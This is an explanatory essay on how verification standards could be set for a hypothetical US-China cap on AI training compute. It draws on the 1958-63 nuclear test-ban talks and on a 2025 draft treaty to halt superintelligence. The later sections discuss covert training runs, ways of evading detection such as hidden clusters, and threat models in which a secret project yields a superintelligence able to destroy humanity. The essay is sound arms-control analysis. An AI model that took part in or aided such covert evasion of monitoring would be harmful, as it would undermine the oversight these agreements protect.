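# Setting AI verification standards when it is uncertain whether secret capability gains would be decisive

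## What a verification standard is, and why disagreement about AI makes it hard to set

Verification is how one state checks whether another is keeping an agreement. No inspectorate finds every violation, so the parties have to agree in advance on a verification standard, which sets how large a violation the checks must catch, with what probability, and how soon. Nuclear negotiators have argued over such standards since the 1950s. In 1963, for example, Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections a year a complete test ban needed. Setting a standard for artificial intelligence is harder because experts and governments disagree about whether a secret lead would decide the contest between two states or barely affect it, whereas the nuclear powers knew roughly what a hidden bomb could do.

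In a hypothetical agreement, two states, one ahead in AI capability (the leader) and the other its closest rival (the follower), promise that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the cap is roughly half of what outside analysts estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Capping computation makes sense because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because very large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders might notice. Each state still fears that the other has a covert project, meaning a secret programme that trains a model above the cap in an undeclared data centre, or in a declared one with false records.

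### The parts of a standard

A run that exceeds the cap by 1% and one that exceeds it a hundredfold both break the agreement, but the parties are unlikely to want to spend the same effort on catching each. Suppose they set the size of violation that verification must catch at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the cap.

How soon inspectors must detect a violation depends on how quickly a cheat can finish the forbidden training run. AI computing power is usually measured in Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 290 days for the forbidden run, and 100,000 would need 29. Inspectors who take six months to discover a violation would catch the smaller site during the run, but they would reach the larger one five months after its model was finished and put to use.

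Detection probability, the chance of finding a violation of a given size within a given time, is meaningless without those two figures. If monitoring has a 10% chance of exposing a covert site in any one month, the chance of exposing the smaller site before its run ends is 1 − 0.9^9.5, or about 63%. For the larger site it is about 10%. (A site with ten times the chips also draws about ten times the power and is presumably easier to spot, so the monthly figure would not really be the same for both.)

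Inspectors may also flag a site where nothing is wrong. The chance of this is the false-alarm rate, and it matters a lot because honest sites vastly outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose inspectors check 200 data centres a year, one of which hides a forbidden run, and their test flags a guilty site 90% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time. On average they will raise about ten false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so about one alarm in twelve will point to real cheating. If a state treats every alarm as a breach, the agreement will soon collapse. A test that requires a stronger signal before raising an alarm will flag fewer innocent sites but miss more cheating. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% lowers detection from 90% to about 43%. Improving both rates at once takes better evidence, which usually means more access for inspectors.

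Somebody then has to decide what an alarm means. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report on the New START nuclear treaty with Russia, separates the collection and analysis of data from their evaluation, in which leaders judge whether the other side has broken the treaty and whether the breach is dangerous. It calls evaluation "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Leaders who conclude that the other side has cheated can raise the matter privately, change their own forces to cancel the advantage, or leave the treaty. A detection figure is useful to them only if it comes with enough certainty and enough time to act.

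### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American officials made that last point their standard for verification. In 1979 Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that the SALT II missile treaty was "adequately" verifiable, meaning that the United States could identify evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, in time to respond sufficiently. The Reagan administration thought the word "adequate" was too weak and demanded "effective" verification, with on-site inspectors as well as satellites, but the test stayed much the same. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable when it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the threat.

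Detection and response together must take less time than the response window, which runs from the start of a secret advance to the last point at which the other side can still counter it. If they take longer, the violator has achieved breakout.

The standard depends mainly on what counts as "militarily significant." New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. A few dozen hidden ones would have broken the treaty without giving Russia any hope of escaping retaliation, so the United States could accept some chance of missing them.

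The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses a far smaller threshold. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its timeliness goal is to detect diversion of such material within one month if it is fresh and within three months if it is in spent reactor fuel. For low-enriched uranium, the goal is one year. These intervals roughly reflect how much work a state would still have to do to make a weapon. Plutonium metal takes about a week to shape for a weapon, whereas low-enriched uranium must first be enriched further. For its accounting checks, the agency has commonly planned on a 90% chance of detecting that a significant quantity is missing, with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less.

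The IAEA worries about one bomb's worth of plutonium, while a president might not have worried about dozens of surplus warheads. The thresholds differ because a first bomb makes a state a nuclear power, whereas adding a few dozen to a large arsenal changes very little. In both cases officials could estimate the harm first and derive the standard from it, though people disputed the estimates. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer needs much less plutonium than the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms, and that the agency should cut that figure by a factor of eight.

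The disagreement over AI is much larger than a factor of eight. For the two states with the computation cap, nobody can yet say whether a covert run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be closer in importance to a first bomb or to a two-thousandth.

### Whether a secret lead would be decisive

Much of the argument depends on two concepts. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate its rivals, whatever they do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises once AI systems do much of AI research. Bostrom considered takeoffs lasting anywhere from minutes to centuries.

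Takeoff speed matters because a lead that stays constant in months can grow or shrink in capability. Let A be capability and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = cA^β

where c is a constant and β measures how strongly better AI speeds up further research. Give the leader a head start of six months and let the follower travel the same path behind it.

- With β = 0, AI does not speed up research at all and progress is steady. If both states start from nothing, the leader is a third ahead after two years (24 months of progress against 18) and only a ninth ahead after five.
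- With β = 1, growth is exponential. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower.
- With β = 2, the curve heads for infinity at a finite date. A year before that date the leader is 1.5 times as capable as the follower, and a month before it seven times.

No real process reaches infinity, and nobody measures capability on a single scale. Still, the equation shows how the same six months can be trivial or overwhelming depending on β, and nobody has established the value of β for AI research.

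Those who expect a fast takeoff think the explosive case is close to the truth. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the best-known version, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In that scenario, AI systems at the leading American company come to make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, a rival three months behind would be about thirteen years behind at the old rate of progress, so a covert project would have to stay hidden for only a few months.

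Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took the opposite view in the same month in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing a method from using it, and argue that use spreads only as fast as people and institutions can change, which has taken decades for general-purpose technologies. Hospitals, factories and armies have to reorganise around a new tool and learn where it fails. On this view, a remarkable model in a secret data centre gives its owner little power for a long time, and a rival can catch up in the meantime.

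The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a large lead in AI would not be decisive, because of nuclear weapons. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors disagree about the main danger. He argues that even artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that matches or exceeds people across most valuable tasks) would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in one blow or build a perfect shield against retaliation. Both tasks are enormously complex, and the attacker could never rehearse them under real conditions. The defender can also add decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its command systems off from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade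 a nuclear-armed peer.

Some of these arguments address different questions. The slow-diffusion argument is most convincing for economic strength and conventional armies, which depend on millions of people changing how they work. It is weaker for what a government could do directly from a data centre, such as breaking into foreign networks. Fearon's argument is about whether a nuclear-armed state would survive, and leaves open how much a rival could take from it without destroying it. It also doesn't apply to a follower without a secure arsenal.

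Even if Fearon is right, the belief that he is wrong can do damage. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike is not technically feasible. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, gives a similar warning. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals have. If she is right, the two states with the computation cap would gain something from verification even if no covert project could be decisive, because each would have less reason to fear one.

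Measurements of today's models do not settle the matter. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks between the two countries, cites Arena scores from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 of 1,503 for the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0. On this kind of scale, a 39-point difference means that the higher-rated model wins about 55% of direct comparisons. Huxiu also gives the gap as 2.7%, but that percentage means little because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. In September 2026, seven or eight of the top twenty models were Chinese, though American models held the first six places.

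So the gap in public chat models is narrow, but the gap in chips may be wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), though he was defending American chip restrictions at the time.

The narrow gap gives some support to those who expect quick catch-up. But it is a gap between released models, which competitors can query, study and imitate. A covert project releases nothing, and a follower can't copy a model it doesn't know exists. User votes on chat answers are also a poor guide to how well a model does AI research, which is the ability that matters for takeoff. A small gap also carries a risk, because one secret training run by either state could change which one is ahead.

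The disagreement is therefore about the length of the response window in the inequality. If Kokotajlo and colleagues are right, the window for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP might be a few weeks, and a system that takes six months to find the violation would be useless. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the window is years long, so six months would be fast enough and the two states could do without some of the most intrusive inspections.

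### Three ways of setting the standard

Negotiators who cannot resolve that argument must still write numbers into the agreement. They could adopt a worst-case standard, which sets the requirement as if any undetected violation would be decisive. It might require a 95% chance of finding any run above the cap before it finishes. They could adopt a tolerance standard, which accepts a stated risk of undetected cheating, such as a one-in-three chance of missing a small covert project for a year, because the expected harm seems bearable. Or they could adopt an adaptive standard, which starts with the looser requirement and tightens it by a rule agreed in advance when specified evidence appears. This evidence, called the trigger, might be a test result showing that AI systems have doubled the pace of AI research.

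The worst-case standard requires intrusive inspections, which can make it less prudent than it appears. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are deeply entangled and often functionally identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets. A state may reasonably refuse that access, leaving no agreement and no inspections to detect violations. A tolerance standard requires less access, but it discourages cheating only if the probability of detection exceeds the deterrence threshold, the lowest probability at which a would-be violator does no better by cheating than by complying. That threshold rises with the value of what a violator could gain. An adaptive standard needs a trigger that both sides trust and that comes while there is still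 time to respond.

### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China do not yet have to choose a verification standard, because they have not agreed to any limits on AI development. Officials from the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held a dialogue on AI in September 2026 within their regular trade consultations, the first under that mechanism according to China's commerce ministry. A few days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the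 White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account tied to China's state broadcaster, said the November round should discuss what makes a risk "major", which events a government must report and how quickly, and what happens if it fails to. Huxiu adds a dispute over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security.

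Like a verification standard, this list includes a severity threshold and a time limit. But an incident channel works when a government wants to tell its rival that something has gone wrong, whereas verification is for cases where a government wants to hide what it is doing.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, ahead of the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development.

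Trump and Xi met on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The promise is substantive but hard to check from outside, because it concerns how a command system works internally. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions no arrangement for checking it. It is less clear whether the formal AI dialogue also convened. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month, and suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

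## The nuclear test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963: three inspections a year or seven

In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, argues that each figure came from a government's judgment about how much doubt it could tolerate, not from a seismologist. That is broadly right, but over the previous five years scientific findings, some of them wrong, had pushed the American figure up and then a long way down.

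Underground tests were the main difficulty in the talks. Distant instruments can pick up the debris and sound waves from a nuclear explosion in the air or the sea, but a deep underground explosion leaves little except seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. An inspection meant sending a team to the source of an unexplained tremor to look for evidence of a blast.

### The Geneva system of 1958

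President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a treaty. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, considered a ban a political decision and suspected that technical talks were a way to delay it. He agreed to the talks anyway, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. As Richards and Zavales recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), the experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, which the United States had conducted in Nevada the year before. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT.

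They also had only one accepted way to tell a blast from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground should first move upward at every distant station, but in an earthquake it first moves downward at some of them. Background noise hides a weak first movement, so identifying smaller tests takes more stations.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts, a number the Soviets called unacceptable. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts, which he estimated could identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system similar to Penney's. Inspectors would have to investigate the other 10%, which the Soviets estimated at 20 events a year and the Americans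 at 100.

The five-kiloton figure was thus a compromise between rival monitoring networks, and apparently was not based on any estimate of the harm a five-kiloton test could do. The experts also did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious unidentified event to qualify for inspection, while the Soviets wanted case-by-case decisions that any member state could veto. Formal negotiations between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened on 31 October, and all three soon stopped testing while they talked.

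### The data of 1959 and the "big hole"

In January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviets that the agreed system was much weaker than the experts had thought. New underground tests in Nevada, the Hardtack II series, suggested that a blast of a given yield resembled a smaller earthquake than previously thought, and smaller earthquakes are more common. The Americans now put the 90% threshold at about 20 kilotons instead of five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China, would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton blasts.

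By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, it was clear that the true figure for those two countries was about zero. Part of the error arose because the Air Force had overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union has. Soviet scientists had challenged the numbers at the time. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford, 2003), reports that the American work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the mistake.

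Scientists from both sides went over the new data together in November and December 1959. They split entirely along national lines, as Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows from the transcripts. Each delegation fitted its own line to the American explosions, with M for seismic magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

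The lines meet at about 45 kilotons, so the two sides nearly agreed about large tests. At one kiloton they differ by 0.55 magnitude units. Because small earthquakes vastly outnumber larger ones, this difference led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes worldwide exceeded a one-kiloton blast each year. The final Soviet estimate was 3,000 and the American estimate was 25,000. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

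Much of the gap came from which readings each side trusted. The Soviets left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the blast, where the structure of the Earth's interior weakens the seismic waves, and the Americans kept them. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and thinks the Americans were genuinely worried about detection.

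The Americans also brought a theory of how a test could be hidden. Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation had worked it out at the suggestion of Edward Teller, a physicist who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory and opposed a ban. The bomb would be set off inside a very large underground cavity. A blast normally deforms the surrounding rock permanently, but if the cavity walls are far enough away, the rock springs back and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter estimated the reduction at up to 300-fold, so a 300-kiloton test might look like a one-kiloton test. Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a ban, defended the theory alongside Latter in Geneva and later said the Soviets "seemed stunned".

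Estimates of the effect varied widely. A White House panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner suggested a factor of ten in March 1959. Project Cowboy, which set off chemical explosions in cavities the following year, supported the principle but indicated a factor below 300. Romney still used a factor of 200 in his testimony to Congress in March 1963. The United States did not test the effect with a nuclear explosion until December 1966, when it set off a 380-ton device in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal was about 70 times weaker than that of an ordinary underground blast.

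Muffling worked, but a country that wanted to cheat still had to make the cavity. Robert Bacher, a physicist advising the government, said in 1959 that muffling a ten-kiloton test would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres. A sphere of that volume is 124 metres across. An American project, which did not have to be kept secret, had a budget of $3.2 million for a cavity to hold a shot of only 100 tons. Richards and Zavales report that by 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting construction.

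The theory nonetheless changed minds in Washington. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that a muffled 100-kiloton test might look like a half-kiloton test. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

### From twenty inspections to seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban only the tests it thought it could police. These were tests in the atmosphere and under water, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. Inspectors would visit a sample of the unidentified events above that threshold, about 20 a year in the Soviet Union.

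The Soviets accepted the threshold in March, provided that nobody tested below it either. Neither side yet understood how much the magnitude of a blast depends on the local rock. According to Richards and Zavales, magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about ten kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The same threshold would have restricted the Soviets about four times as tightly as the Americans.

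Only the leaders could settle the number of inspections, and their summit in Paris that May collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In July Moscow offered three a year. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Geneva talks ended without agreement in January 1962, and negotiations resumed that March in a larger conference of eighteen nations. The bargaining over inspections on Soviet territory went like this:

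| Date | American demand per year | Soviet offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| After the treaty of August 1963 | 7 | none |

Better seismology explains much of the American retreat. Newer records lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. By August 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events of that size.

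Khrushchev returned to two or three inspections for different reasons. He told Kennedy in January 1963 that he still thought inspection unnecessary and was offering it only to get an agreement. He also seems to have thought that the Americans had already lowered their number close to his. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) corrected the impression that his negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned a figure between two and four. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work, but the Soviets would not go above three.

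### Why seismology could not settle the number

Suppose that in one year the Soviet Union has twelve unexplained earthquakes and carries out one secret test. If inspectors choose at random among the thirteen events, and always recognise a test site when they reach it, three inspections have a 23% chance of finding the test and seven have a 54% chance. If it needs three tests to learn anything useful, and carries them all out that year, the chance of finding at least one is 52% with three inspections and 88% with seven.

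These assumptions are crude. Inspectors could probably choose better than at random, but Harold Brown, who advised the American delegation, thought that an on-site inspection had a "very small" probability of success. Game theorists soon began to study how best to use a small quota, in a new subject called inspection games. Still, the arithmetic separates the number of unexplained earthquakes, which seismologists could estimate, from the question of whether a 52% risk of exposure would deter Khrushchev, which they had no way to answer.

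Three inspections might have been enough under an earlier American standard. In May 1960, American officials had settled on inspecting 20% of unidentified events above magnitude 4.75. Three inspections would have covered 20% to 30% of the 10 to 15 such events expected in 1962. But this comparison makes the Soviet offer look better than it was, because in 1962 the United States had dropped the threshold and wanted to ban smaller tests too, which are easily confused with a far larger number of earthquakes.

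American officials also disagreed about what inspections were for. In March 1959 Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, said that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". This worried John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who thought the idea was new. Conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad system.

More data would not necessarily have led them to agree. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that what people should conclude from an ambiguous signal depends on how likely they thought cheating was beforehand. If a signal is twice as likely to come from a test as from an earthquake, someone who thought cheating was 1% likely should raise that to 2%, while someone who thought it was 30% likely should raise that to 46%.

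The Soviets also feared that inspectors would spy. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The fear was reasonable. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* notes that evidence of compliance can also help an enemy aim its missiles, and Eisenhower himself valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. That might have protected a particular base, but it would have done little for a government that wanted to hide its general weakness.

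### Whether a few small tests would have mattered

Bethe thought that secret testing would gain the Soviets little. In 1958 a panel he led concluded that, with monitoring in place, they could not significantly improve their weapons without a great risk of detection, except at small yields. Later that year he told Herter that the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield". Teller was most interested in the small yields that Bethe's panel had excluded from its conclusion. Livermore wanted to develop small battlefield weapons, and Teller pointed out that Americans did not know what the Soviets had done at those yields.

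In 1962, Paul Nitze, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, estimated that the proposed system could detect tests down to 1.5 to 3 kilotons in tuff, a volcanic rock, and 10 to 20 kilotons in loose sediment. He said the Soviets could still study most of the important principles of weapons design with tests below those limits. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted that a ban carried some risk but thought the United States would be in more danger without one, because more countries would then be free to test.

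Officials had the argument again in 1965, when the United States considered a new attempt at a ban. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), which led American work on the negotiations, recorded both positions in a secret history. The agency held that undetected tests "would normally be small and unlikely to have a significant impact" on the strategic balance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, replied that tests below the detection threshold could produce significant results and might shift the balance in the Soviet Union's favour. They also thought a few inspections would make little difference, because nobody would have a reason to request one after a test that instruments had missed, and by that reasoning seven inspections were hardly better than three.

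### What sank the comprehensive ban

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty contains no inspection or monitoring provisions, because the parties assumed that each could detect the forbidden tests from outside. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week.

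Worst-case demands are a better explanation for the retreat from a wider treaty in 1959 than for the failure to agree on one in 1963. In 1959, an inflated earthquake count and a theoretical muffling factor pushed Eisenhower towards a partial ban while all three powers were observing a moratorium. The seven inspections a year sought in 1963 were not a worst-case standard, since no quota could deal with a muffled test that went unnoticed, and Kennedy was willing to accept fewer.

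By then the Joint Chiefs' verification standard, the strictest, mattered mainly because their opposition could have defeated a treaty in the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds vote. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) describes a meeting on 17 April at which their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, said that a test ban was not in the national interest. Better seismometers would have met only some of the Chiefs' objections, because they also argued that month that American superiority required "an energetic test program in all environments". Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have approved a comprehensive ban even if the two governments had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

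American officials also doubted that the Soviet offer was serious. At the April meeting, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether there was any reason to believe Moscow wanted a treaty. In July the Americans tried to arrange talks between Frank Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, and Soviet seismologists, but were told that all of them were away or unavailable. After the partial treaty, Moscow withdrew its offer of inspections. The withdrawal does not prove that the offer had been a bluff, because Khrushchev had always called it a political concession, and the partial treaty gave him less reason to make one.

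Later events provide a rough check on these explanations. By July 1965 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had calculated that, with better detection, three inspections a year would be as effective as seven would have been in 1963. This closed the gap between the two sides' earlier positions, but no comprehensive ban followed. Moscow now refused all inspections, and the Joint Chiefs still objected. The comparison is imperfect, because the end of most atmospheric tests had probably reduced public pressure for a wider ban, but it suggests that the four disputed inspections were not the main obstacle.

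In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) finds that governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want a treaty and believe that workable checks will not cost too much. They fail to agree partly because rivals who police each other are tempted to cheat and spy, and partly because opponents of arms control make real technical difficulties harder to solve. "Adequate" verification is therefore a political settlement about how much doubt to accept, and evidence can only narrow the range of plausible settlements. This account has a weakness, which is that almost any failed negotiation can look in hindsight like a lack of political will. The events of 1965 support the account better than most, because the technical requirement changed while the political opposition remained.

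Daley applies Gallagher's argument to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor all AI training runs above a certain amount of computation. Negotiators would have to agree on a verification standard for hidden runs. Daley expects some objections to expose real flaws and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

To tell them apart, he wants the parties to agree in advance on which methods of evasion to test, and to have independent teams repeat the tests and state their uncertainty. The muffling dispute supports this proposal, since seven years passed between the claim of a 300-fold reduction and the first nuclear measurement. He also wants joint technical work to begin before the parties become committed to their positions, as an international group of seismic experts later did for the test ban.

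A limit on computation would have a similar flaw to the magnitude 4.75 threshold, which corresponded to different yields in Nevada and Kazakhstan. The same amount of computation produces more capable models as training methods improve, so negotiators would have to keep revising the limit.

The comparison is weaker on the stakes. The United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals by 1963, and the Joint Chiefs feared that secret tests would shift the balance between them. Daley acknowledges that a large enough lead in AI might instead give one state a lasting monopoly. A leading state that expected this would have little reason to accept any monitoring, however few inspections its rival requested.

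## The 2025 draft treaty to halt superintelligence: a standard built for the worst case

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, have drafted a treaty because they fear that a secret AI project could kill everyone, whereas the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared for the nuclear balance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing systems. Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025 and again in July 2026, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference.

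The draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence as an AI so much better than people at thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce one, so any unauthorised training run above the draft's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This makes the draft a worst-case standard, because nobody would have to show that a particular violation was dangerous.

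### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the cap in the hypothetical agreement described earlier. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to open its code and data to review and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the run used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. By the authors' count, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit in mid-2025. Such models would stay in use, since developers have released many of them for anyone to download, but the draft caps further training of them at 10²³ FLOP.

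A limit on training would not work if states could hide chips, so each state would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models on them. Inspectors might install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared computations to check the results. If they still could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Factories would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track their output.

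An appendix sets a timetable for the search, starting with the largest sites:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The training times assume fast, low-precision arithmetic, so they are shorter than the rates used earlier in this reference would give. Except for the very largest sites, which are hard to hide anyway, the deadlines for responding roughly match the time a forbidden training run would take to finish. According to the paper, sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, sites with 1,000 may or may not be, and sites with fewer than 100 are likely to be difficult. Its timetable also gives states two years to register the smallest clusters, although the treaty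 text requires them all to be registered within 120 days.

Better algorithms could still make models more capable within the limits, so the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across small sites, and more efficient AI chips. On banned topics, it also prohibits funding, publishing and teaching. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in companies. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier.

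### When one side suspects the other

A state that suspects another can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. It can also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 visits a year, about as many as Washington wanted in 1960.

But each visit needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union wanted to in 1958. The draft treaty bases its inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the host no right of refusal. No state has ever used that procedure, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

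Because of the veto, the draft depends heavily on spying and force. The United States and China would each gather their own intelligence. Any state with credible evidence that another was breaking the limits to build superintelligence, or was about to, could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. It should try sanctions and appeals to the United Nations first if there is time. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone, and the other parties would agree not to treat the attack as a provocation.

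It is hard to imagine Beijing or Washington taking an attack on its own data centres so calmly. The paper responds that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the treaty limit it.

### Why one failure would be too many

The authors contrast their aim with the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs anyway. The world has survived those failures, but the authors think it would not survive a comparable failure with superintelligence, which "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

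Their reasoning can be put as a simple inequality. Stricter verification is worth having if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the reduction in the chance that a covert project succeeds, L is the loss if it does, and C is the cost of the extra verification. If L is human extinction, even a tiny Δp outweighs any ordinary cost.

A long halt makes the standard stricter still. If a covert project has a 1% chance of succeeding each year, the chance that it succeeds within thirty years is 26%. Keeping the thirty-year chance to 1% would require a yearly chance of about 0.03%.

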